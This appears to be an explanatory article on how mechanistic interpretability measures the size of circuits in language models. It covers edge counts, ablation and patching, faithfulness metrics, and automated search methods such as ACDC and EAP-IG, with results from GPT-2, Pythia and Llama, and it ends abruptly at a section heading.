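# The size of a mechanistic explanation of a language model's response to a simple prompt

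## What a circuit is and what is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. When a language model completes "36+59=" with "95", researchers want to know which parts of the model produced the 95 and how information passed between them. The answer is usually a circuit, a graph of part of the model's computation. Reported sizes range from a few dozen parts to millions of connections, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers count.

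### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words, fragments of words, or short runs of digits. Models differ in how they split the text. Llama-3, for example, splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*).

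The model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and from then on keeps one running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is only the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

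A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. Each head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at the current and earlier positions to determine how much weight each position gets, then copies over a weighted mix of their value vectors. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) starts with these as the candidates for its circuit.

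After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore tend to measure behaviour by a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). The average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

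The logit difference also suits the architecture, because parts of the model add vectors to the residual stream, so a part can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference. Its effect on a probability depends on what the rest of the model contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

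### Why neurons gave way to features

A neuron would be a natural small unit to count if it responded to one recognisable thing. Some neurons in image models do, such as those that respond to curves, but this seems to be rare in language models, where most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, with the directions nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to each other.

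Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a model to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was rarely present, the model stored more than two despite some interference, because two rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of noise.

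If real models work this way, the direction is the better unit. In most recent work, a feature is a learned direction in a model's activations that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept someone can name. Heads and neurons come with the architecture, but researchers have to train a second network to find features, and that network reconstructs the original activations imperfectly. It isn't settled whether features are always useful enough to justify this extra step and the error it introduces. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that features from sparse autoencoders (one common kind of second network) did no better than neurons at locating the variables a model uses to solve a task.

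### Nodes, edges and the full graph

Everything the model computes on a prompt can be represented as one graph. The nodes are units of a kind the researcher chooses, such as attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features. An edge is a direct influence of one node on a later one. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

The full graph is dense because every node adds its output to the residual stream and every later node takes its input from the stream. Each node's input is therefore a sum with one term from each earlier node, and each term counts as one edge. Researchers normally draw three edges from each earlier node to an attention head, for the query, the key and the value, because a node can affect which positions a head attends to without affecting what the head copies from them.

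If each head and MLP block counts as a node, along with the embedding and the logits, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes. A head in the first layer has only the embedding before it, so it receives 3 edges. A head in the second layer has the embedding, 12 heads and an MLP block before it, so it receives 42 edges from 14 sources. A head in the last layer receives 432. Together the heads receive 31,320 edges, the MLP blocks 1,014 and the logits 157, for a total of 32,491. The same count for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, gives 386,713. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses these totals. Llama-3.2-1B has about three and a half times as many heads as GPT-2 small but about twelve times as many edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

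Other choices of what to count as a node give different totals for the same model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts only the attention heads, which reduces GPT-2 small to 28,512 possible edges, of which 1,051 pass a statistical test for a real connection. Haklay and colleagues count each node separately at every token position, so the total also depends on prompt length.

| Model | Nodes | Possible edges | Source |
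|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | heads only | 28,512 | *The Communication Map of a Transformer* |
| GPT-2 small | heads, MLP blocks, embedding, logits | 32,491 | Wu and Barez |
| GPT-2 small | the same kinds, once per token position, IOI prompts | about 593,000 | Haklay and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | heads, MLP blocks, embedding, logits | 386,713 | Wu and Barez |
| Llama-3-8B | the same kinds, once per token position, IOI prompts | about 25.7 million | Haklay and colleagues |

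The choice of unit changes percentages too. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, and recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1%, which is also correct, because they count pairs of a head and a token position.

Counting neurons instead of blocks changes the size of a circuit even more. One layer of Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads and a single MLP block, but that block contains 8,192 neurons. In the IOI circuit that *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports for this model, the first layer keeps its MLP block but none of its heads. The circuit includes 4,600 of that block's neurons, so the layer counts as either one node or 4,600, depending on the unit.

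Mueller and colleagues propose using edges as the common unit in such cases. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including a fraction of a block's neurons counts as including that fraction of the block's edges. By this measure, circuits made of whole nodes score much worse than circuits made of single edges, probably because each node adds so many edges.

### Taking parts out

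To learn whether a node matters, researchers overwrite its activation with another value and check how the output changes. This is called ablation. They can't just delete the node, because later nodes still need some input in its place, so the choice of replacement value is important.

Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that later nodes may depend on a node's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation replaces the node's activation with its average over some set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the node's activation on one other prompt, often called the corrupted prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that repeating resample ablation over many prompts differs from mean ablation because it averages the effects of many different insertions instead of inserting an average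 activation.

Both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep the rest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers this an advantage because it lets researchers ignore generic grammar processing. However, the resulting circuit covers only a difference between prompts, not everything the model does with one. For example, if the corrupted version of "36+59=" is "36+52=", the nodes that represent that this is an addition, or that a number should come next, do the same thing on both prompts and are not counted.

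Activation patching is the standard way to run such an experiment on a single pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP block, with the saved one.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
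4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

A large shift means the overwritten activation carries information about which landmark it is. Overwriting a node changes what every later node receives from it. Researchers can also patch a single edge, so that only one later node gets the substitute. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states that patching a node is the same as patching all the edges that leave it.

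The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting corrupted activations into a run on the original prompt shows which nodes are necessary for the behaviour, and putting original activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If nodes A and B can each produce the answer without the other, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested only for necessity, one node at a time, would conclude that neither node does anything. Testing only for sufficiency in the same way would miss both nodes when the output needs A and B together, because restoring one of them is not enough.

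### Scoring a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it at once and see how much of the behaviour is left. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Most recent work normalises it:

```
faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)
```

Each term is the same measurement, usually a logit difference, taken on the circuit alone, the full model, or the model with every node ablated. When the replacement activations come from a corrupted prompt, ablating every node amounts to running the model on that prompt.

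In an invented example, the prompt is "36+59=", the corrupted prompt is "36+52=", and the measure is the logit of "95" minus the logit of "88". If the full model scores +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and the circuit alone scores +2.4, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 would score 0, favouring neither answer. With a baseline like this one, a circuit that "recovers 60% of the behaviour" would score +0.8, only slightly favouring 95. Wang and colleagues calculate their 87% without a corrupted baseline, from a circuit that scores 0.46 less than the full model's 3.56.

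The faithfulness score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. Wu and Barez give examples from multiple-choice questions put to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where they measured a difference in probability. On one question, this difference was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the corrupted run and 0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 edges. That gives the circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, mostly because the denominator is so small. Another circuit of the same size had a faithfulness of −1.57. A value above 1 is no better than 1 if the aim is to describe what the model does. It can arise because the circuit leaves out nodes that push against the right answer. Wu and Barez therefore prefer a variant that penalises deviations in both directions and stays between 0 and 1.

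High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful and still half the story. Their test for circuit completeness is to remove the same set of nodes K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compare. Writing F for the average logit difference, and C∖K for the circuit without K, the quantity

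```
| F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) |
```

should be small for every choice of K inside the circuit. In the example, let K be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Nothing remains of C, while M still answers correctly through the other copy, and the large gap exposes the omission. Testing every K is out of the question even for 26 heads, so in practice researchers sample.

Minimality asks the opposite, whether the circuit contains anything it doesn't need. For each node v there should be some set K of other circuit nodes such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a clear difference:

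```
| F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K) |   is large for some K
```

The set K accounts for redundancy. If two nodes in the circuit do the same job in parallel, neither looks necessary until the other is removed.

Researchers still use these criteria. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies all three and cautions that an exact decomposition of a model's output into parts is true by definition, so it does not test faithfulness. Researchers most often skip minimality. Heimersheim and Nanda say that much of the literature claims only to have found a sufficient set of parts, not the smallest one. Most published sizes are therefore upper bounds on the size needed to reach the same accuracy.

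### Three meanings of "how large"

The size of an explanation can mean how many parts are active on the prompt, how many are enough to reproduce the behaviour to a stated accuracy, or how many a person has to read.

The number of active heads and MLP blocks is uninformative, since practically all of them output something on every prompt. The number of active features is more informative, because most features are inactive at any given moment. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs of the active features on single prompts. They find on the order of a hundred active features per token position in the models they study, and the graphs can have millions of edges even when the prompt is short.

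The number that suffices is smaller. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. A circuit's size can only be interpreted alongside its accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and score the whole curve rather than a single point.

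Even a pruned graph is too large for a person to take in. Ameisen and colleagues report that it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar features and publish a simplified diagram with one box per group. The number of boxes depends partly on the model and partly on how much detail the person drawing the diagram chose to merge.

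## Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks

Researchers found the first detailed circuits in language models by hand. They patched one node at a time to see which affected the logits directly, then looked for the earlier nodes that fed into those, and worked back towards the input. Later methods automate this search and return circuits ranging from 68 edges to hundreds of thousands. Much of that variation comes from the search method.

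### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards in this way through the IOI task in GPT-2 small. In their account, when the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Twenty-six of the 144 heads carry this out, in seven classes:

1. Two previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. The position after the first "John" then holds a record that John came just before.
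2. Three duplicate-token heads, working at the second "John", attend back to the first one and write a signal that this name has already occurred.
3. Four induction heads produce the same signal by another route. They use the records left by the previous-token heads to find the place where John came up before.
4. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) carry the signal to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Their output changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to John.
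5. Three name-mover heads at the last position attend to the names in the sentence, by now mostly to Mary, and copy the name into the output.
6. Two negative name-mover heads do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges against confident mistakes.
7. Eight backup name-mover heads do little on an ordinary prompt but take over the copying when the name movers are missing.

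The backup heads make up almost a third of the circuit. Wang and colleagues discovered them because ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only about 5%. They also tried a circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer of the early ones. It was about as faithful as the full circuit but failed the completeness test. So the number of heads doubles if the explanation has to cover what the model does when parts of it are missing, as well as on a normal run.

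The count also leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues kept all 12 running in their tests, so 26 is the number of heads needed when every MLP block is still active.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* describes the other well-known circuit from this period, in which MLP blocks have a much more visible role. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Heads in the middle layers attend to the "32" and pass it to the last position, where MLP blocks in the last four layers raise the probability of larger numbers. The circuit recovers about 90% of the model's preference for valid years over invalid ones.

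### Automated search

Finding circuits like these took a great deal of manual work. In 2023 Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated one part of it, the choice of edges, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, begins with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it patches the incoming edges one at a time with values from a corrupted prompt. It then checks how far the output has moved from the full model's output, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes the edge e for good when

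```
KL(model ‖ H without e) − KL(model ‖ H) < τ
```

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit. The circuit also depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If two edges do the same job and only one is needed, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. This overlap shows agreement with the earlier work but doesn't measure what share of the behaviour these edges recover, so the count can't be compared directly with the 90% figure for the manual circuit.

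ACDC is slow because it has to rerun the model for every edge. Wu and Barez timed it at about five hours on an NVIDIA A100 for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces these repeated runs with an estimate. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once on the corrupted one, then uses one backward pass to compute how steeply the behaviour score L would change with each edge's value. The score of an edge is that slope multiplied by the change in value:

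```
score(e) = (corrupted value of e − original value of e) · (slope of L with respect to e)
```

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the two values. Suppose L rises one for one with an edge's value up to 1 and is flat after that, and the edge's value is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge would lower L by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

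Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Their version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over several steps between the corrupted input and the original. If the edge's value moves evenly from 0 to 2 in five steps, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the change of −2 gives −0.8, close to the true −1. Each step requires another pass through the model, but one pass covers all edges. Wu and Barez found that EAP and EAP-IG each took under ten seconds, while ACDC took five hours.

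The scores only rank the edges, so the researcher still has to choose a circuit. The simplest method is to take the N highest-scoring edges. Another is to start at the output and add only edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit, so that everything stays connected. Wu and Barez found the two methods about equally good on three tasks in GPT-2 small. For a circuit of 300,000 edges in a larger model, the connected method took 12 minutes and the simple one took less than a tenth of a second.

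Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues presented in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* in 2024, selects edges jointly instead of scoring each one separately. It gives every edge a number between 0 (corrupted value) and 1 (original value) and trains all these numbers together by gradient descent, with the model's own weights frozen. The training objective rewards output close to the full model's and penalises keeping edges. At the end, each number is rounded to 0 or 1. The method requires a training run, but unlike EAP it accounts for how edges work in combination. On standard GPT-2 tasks, it found circuits with less than half as many edges as those found by earlier methods, at equal faithfulness. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that matched the full model's performance with under 0.04% of the edges.

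### Circuit sizes in larger models

Percentages of this kind are common in recent work, partly because the raw counts have become large. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for circuits behind gendered predictions in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, such as completing "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she". They ranked edges with EAP-IG and tested the top 10,000, the top 20,000 and so on to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the behaviour. They describe these circuits as quite small, since 10,000 edges are under 1% of the total in models of this size and 100,000 are under 7%. Both figures are sizes they chose to test, so they don't show how many edges it takes to recover 80%. Still, 10,000 edges, the smallest size they tested, is about 150 times the number in ACDC's greater-than circuit and nearly a third of the number in all of GPT-2 small.

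In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method, ACDC, to five Pythia models, which makes the effect of scale easier to see. The task was to copy from earlier in the prompt. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should output D. They ran ACDC 15 times on each model, with different sets of words. The share of edges that ACDC kept fell from 29–32% in Pythia-70m to 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4b, depending on the words. The table gives averages, with edge counts calculated from the percentages.

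| Model | Possible edges | Share kept | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 42% |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 92% |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 93% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 88% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the circuit grows more than fivefold, but its percentage of the full graph falls to an eleventh of its starting value because the full graph grows sixtyfold. Pythia-1b does not fit the trend because it has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410m, despite having more parameters.

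Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of possible edges, so here a lower percentage does mean fewer edges. But the Pythia-1.4b circuit is less accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, and on the prompts used to choose it, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.29 for Pythia-410m and 0.50 for Pythia-1.4b. Moving to the next threshold up or down changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between these two models' circuits.

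Percentages from different papers may also be based on different totals. Pythia-160m and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but the totals here are 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m and 32,491 for GPT-2 small. The Pythia totals match a count of one edge from each earlier node to a head, while the GPT-2 total includes three.

The search method had a larger effect than any of this. In Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues built circuits from EAP-IG's top-ranked edges, using as many edges as ACDC had kept. These circuits got 2% of answers right, compared with 88% for ACDC's. With five times as many edges, EAP-IG's circuits reached 60%. A researcher who had used only EAP-IG would have concluded that copying takes more than 11,000 edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge independently, so its top-ranked edges may not form connected paths. This may explain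 the gap, although building connected circuits made little difference in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG performed best in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, so it is not a weak method in general.

### A single prompt and a whole task

Each circuit described so far covers a whole task. Researchers score each edge on hundreds of prompts of the same kind, then average the scores to get one circuit for all of them. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer to one prompt requires a circuit for that prompt, which Wu and Barez call a query circuit.

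When Wu and Barez allowed 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the query circuits, which explain single prompts, recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while the task circuit recovered about 65%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first is an average over separate prompts and the second is a score for the whole dataset. Even so, the query circuits would be expected to do at least as well, since a single prompt can use only part of what the task requires and should need fewer edges.

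Wu and Barez give two reasons. The first is that slopes measured on one prompt are noisy, so an edge that carries irrelevant information can get a high score by accident, which averaging over many prompts makes less likely. The second is that EAP-IG scores each edge as if it alone were ablated, but building a circuit means ablating thousands of edges together, and their effects don't simply add up.

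The problem was much worse on questions not designed for circuit research. Wu and Barez tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Their corrupted prompt kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit covers only what the model gets from the question. On the astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, 26% of the total, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. Averaging over more steps, up to 1,000, didn't help.

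They compared circuits on single questions by their bounded variant of faithfulness, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

```
NDF = 1 − min( |1 − faithfulness| , 1 )
```

In the earlier example of "36+59=", the circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 also has an NDF of 0.8. A circuit that overshoots the full model's +4 and scores +5.6 has a faithfulness of 1.2, but its NDF is again 0.8. The NDF is 0 for any circuit that scores further from the full model than the corrupted run does. When NDFs are averaged across questions, overshooting on one question can no longer make up for falling short on another. The practical floor is above 0 on the multiple-choice questions, where random circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 because the options alone lead the model to favour some answers.

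While testing EAP-IG, Wu and Barez noticed that it could fail on a prompt and yet succeed on a paraphrase of it, in the sense that the edges it picked for the paraphrase worked well on the original. They turned this into a search method, best-of-N sampling:

1. Have another language model write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score all edges with EAP-IG on the original and on each paraphrase, which gives ten rankings.
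3. Take the top edges of each ranking, up to the chosen size, to make ten circuits.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

With 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total), the best of the ten circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 across nine MMLU subjects. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same average.

Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that one then reports inflates the result, so Wu and Barez tested how much luck alone could achieve. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck doesn't explain the score of 0.6 at 5,000 edges. Averaging the ten rankings into one was no better than using the original question alone, perhaps because averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

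They also tested whether circuits with a high NDF are more useful for changing the model's behaviour. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical pronoun, they looked for gender-related features at the nodes of the best and the worst of ten circuits and set those features to zero. The logit difference between the pronouns shrank by 0.81 on average with the best circuits and by 0.23 with the worst. The reduction per feature was also larger with the best circuits, so the gap was not only due to the number of features removed.

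Most of the large edge count was therefore due to the search method. A circuit of 5,000 edges existed, but EAP-IG needed forty times as many to reach the same score. Even 5,000 may be far too high, since it is the best of only ten attempts with a noisy method, and more paraphrases gave further, though diminishing, gains. The accuracy at this size is also fairly modest. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 edges are 0.3% of the total and reached an NDF of only 0.4, although plain EAP-IG did not reach that score with 300,000.

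### Changing the wording

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one wording of a task works on another. They studied four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and wrote several variants of each task, such as "10 + 50 =" and "What is the sum of 20 and 40? Answer:" for arithmetic. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges for each variant, then ran it on the others. They counted a failure when a circuit scored clearly below the one found on the variant being tested.

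Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. These totals are limited evidence about the effect of wording, because 101 of the pairs come from a single task, entity binding. In that task, the model is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to output what one of the boxes contains. Most of the task's variants differ in the length of the list or in the position of the item asked about. Position made a large difference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the circuit for the first item in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on first items and 0.27 on eighth items.

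Results varied across the other tasks. Of the 21 IOI pairs, three transferred both ways, 14 one way and four not at all. The IOI variants included a third person, a change in the order of the names, and a passive sentence. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could do arithmetic reliably, and of the five arithmetic pairs, three transferred both ways and two one way. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways.

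Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. That is plausible for the eight positions in a list, because transfer gets steadily worse as the positions get further apart. It is less certain for an isolated failure. They allowed for noise by resampling the test prompts, not by repeating the search, so they would miss a case where EAP-IG happened to pick a poor set of edges for one variant. But they used 600 prompts for each search, which should make such accidents rarer than with a single prompt.

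In their other experiment, they mixed arithmetic and entity binding prompts in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with 5% of the edges. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored 0.92 on arithmetic, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding. Each scored close to zero or below on the other task. So a single circuit of this size can be faithful to a set of prompts that the model handles in two different ways.

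It also follows that the arithmetic circuit was much larger than necessary. Only 43% of the edges in the mixed circuit also occur in the arithmetic circuit. Since the two circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit lacks more than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on arithmetic. Some of the new edges may have replaced the missing ones, but the size of the arithmetic circuit still doesn't measure how many edges the model needs.

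### Different edges, same behaviour

A failed transfer suggests two mechanisms, while a difference in edges alone does not. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their Pythia experiment to separate these cases. They kept the copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

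Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the circuits had specialised. But the overlap was low in either case. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 37%. Of the edges found across all three runs on a band, only 21–27% appeared in every run. Despite the low overlap, circuits tested on the prompts from another run of the same band kept, on average, between 99% and 102% of their accuracy in every model.

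Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band in particular. They added these edges to the edges common to all five conditions and measured the gain. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain on the other bands was 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. They also took the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In all models above 70M parameters, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, which would be unlikely if the bands used different internal codes. The tests can detect real differences. In small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, they showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as in structure.

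So different edge sets can implement the same mechanism, at least for copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement with similar results, but they did not examine differences between token positions or between features inside a node. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze report a related case in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the circuit for guessing gender from stereotypes, as in "The nurse identifies as", and ran it on prompts where a pronoun indicates the gender, as in "She identifies as". Its faithfulness was 1.0, higher than that of the circuit they had found on the pronoun prompts.

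This makes the size of any single circuit harder to interpret. Many of its edges are there because the search had to keep one of several possible routes. Counting only the edges that every circuit shares leaves out too many. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, because where the model has several routes, no particular one appears in all five. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

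A lenient test can also make the shared edges look far more accurate than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit, even edges the search did not select. In Pythia-1.4b, this raises the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. If a study uses this test but reports only the number of selected edges as its circuit's size, the accuracy it reports is that of a much larger graph.

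## How the size depends on the accuracy demanded

When a circuit is built from a ranking of edges, its faithfulness changes as it grows, and its reported size is the size at which faithfulness reaches a chosen level. If two models' curves of faithfulness against circuit size cross, the chosen level also determines which model has the smaller circuit.

### Two curves that cross

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Both started from the released model and trained on the same further billion tokens of web text, one in the ordinary way and the other adversarially. In the adversarial training, half of the loss came from text whose token embeddings had been shifted slightly to make prediction harder. Both versions still got over 99% of IOI prompts right, so a difference in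 circuit size doesn't reflect a difference in ability.

Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts, swapping the two names to make the corrupted prompts, and measured the faithfulness of circuits of 16 sizes. The table shows the upper part of the range.

| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
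| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At 70% faithfulness, the standard model's circuit has 512 edges and the adversarially trained model's has 1,000. At 80% and 85%, both circuits have 1,000 edges. At 90%, the standard model's circuit grows to 4,000 edges, while the adversarially trained model's stays at 1,000. At 95%, the standard model's has 16,000 and the adversarially trained model's has 2,000.

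These ratios exaggerate the gap between the curves. At 1,000 edges the two models differ by only 0.04, but the standard model's curve is almost flat from there to 8,000 edges, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes the number of edges needed to reach it. The adversarially trained model's curve also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. If a circuit had to reach 95% and stay there at every larger size tested, the standard model would need 16,000 edges and the adversarially trained model 8,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

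Elimadi ran the search once per model on one set of prompts, so the noise in each curve is unknown. But the adversarially trained model's advantage at high thresholds recurred in other models. Six versions adversarially trained with attacks of different strengths all needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. In a second pair, trained on a different corpus, the standard model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the adversarially trained one needed 1,000 and 2,000. The order at 70% was reversed in this pair, with the adversarially trained model needing 512 edges and the standard one 1,000.

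Comparisons between tasks also depend on the threshold. In the standard model, reaching 85% takes 128 edges for the greater-than task and 1,000 for IOI, while reaching 95% takes 8,000 and 16,000. IOI needs about eight times as many edges as greater-than at 85%, but only twice as many at 95%. For greater-than, the top 64 edges in Elimadi's ranking score 0.66, which gives a rough idea of what ACDC's 68 edges for that task might recover, although ACDC may choose its edges better.

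### What an 85% threshold decides

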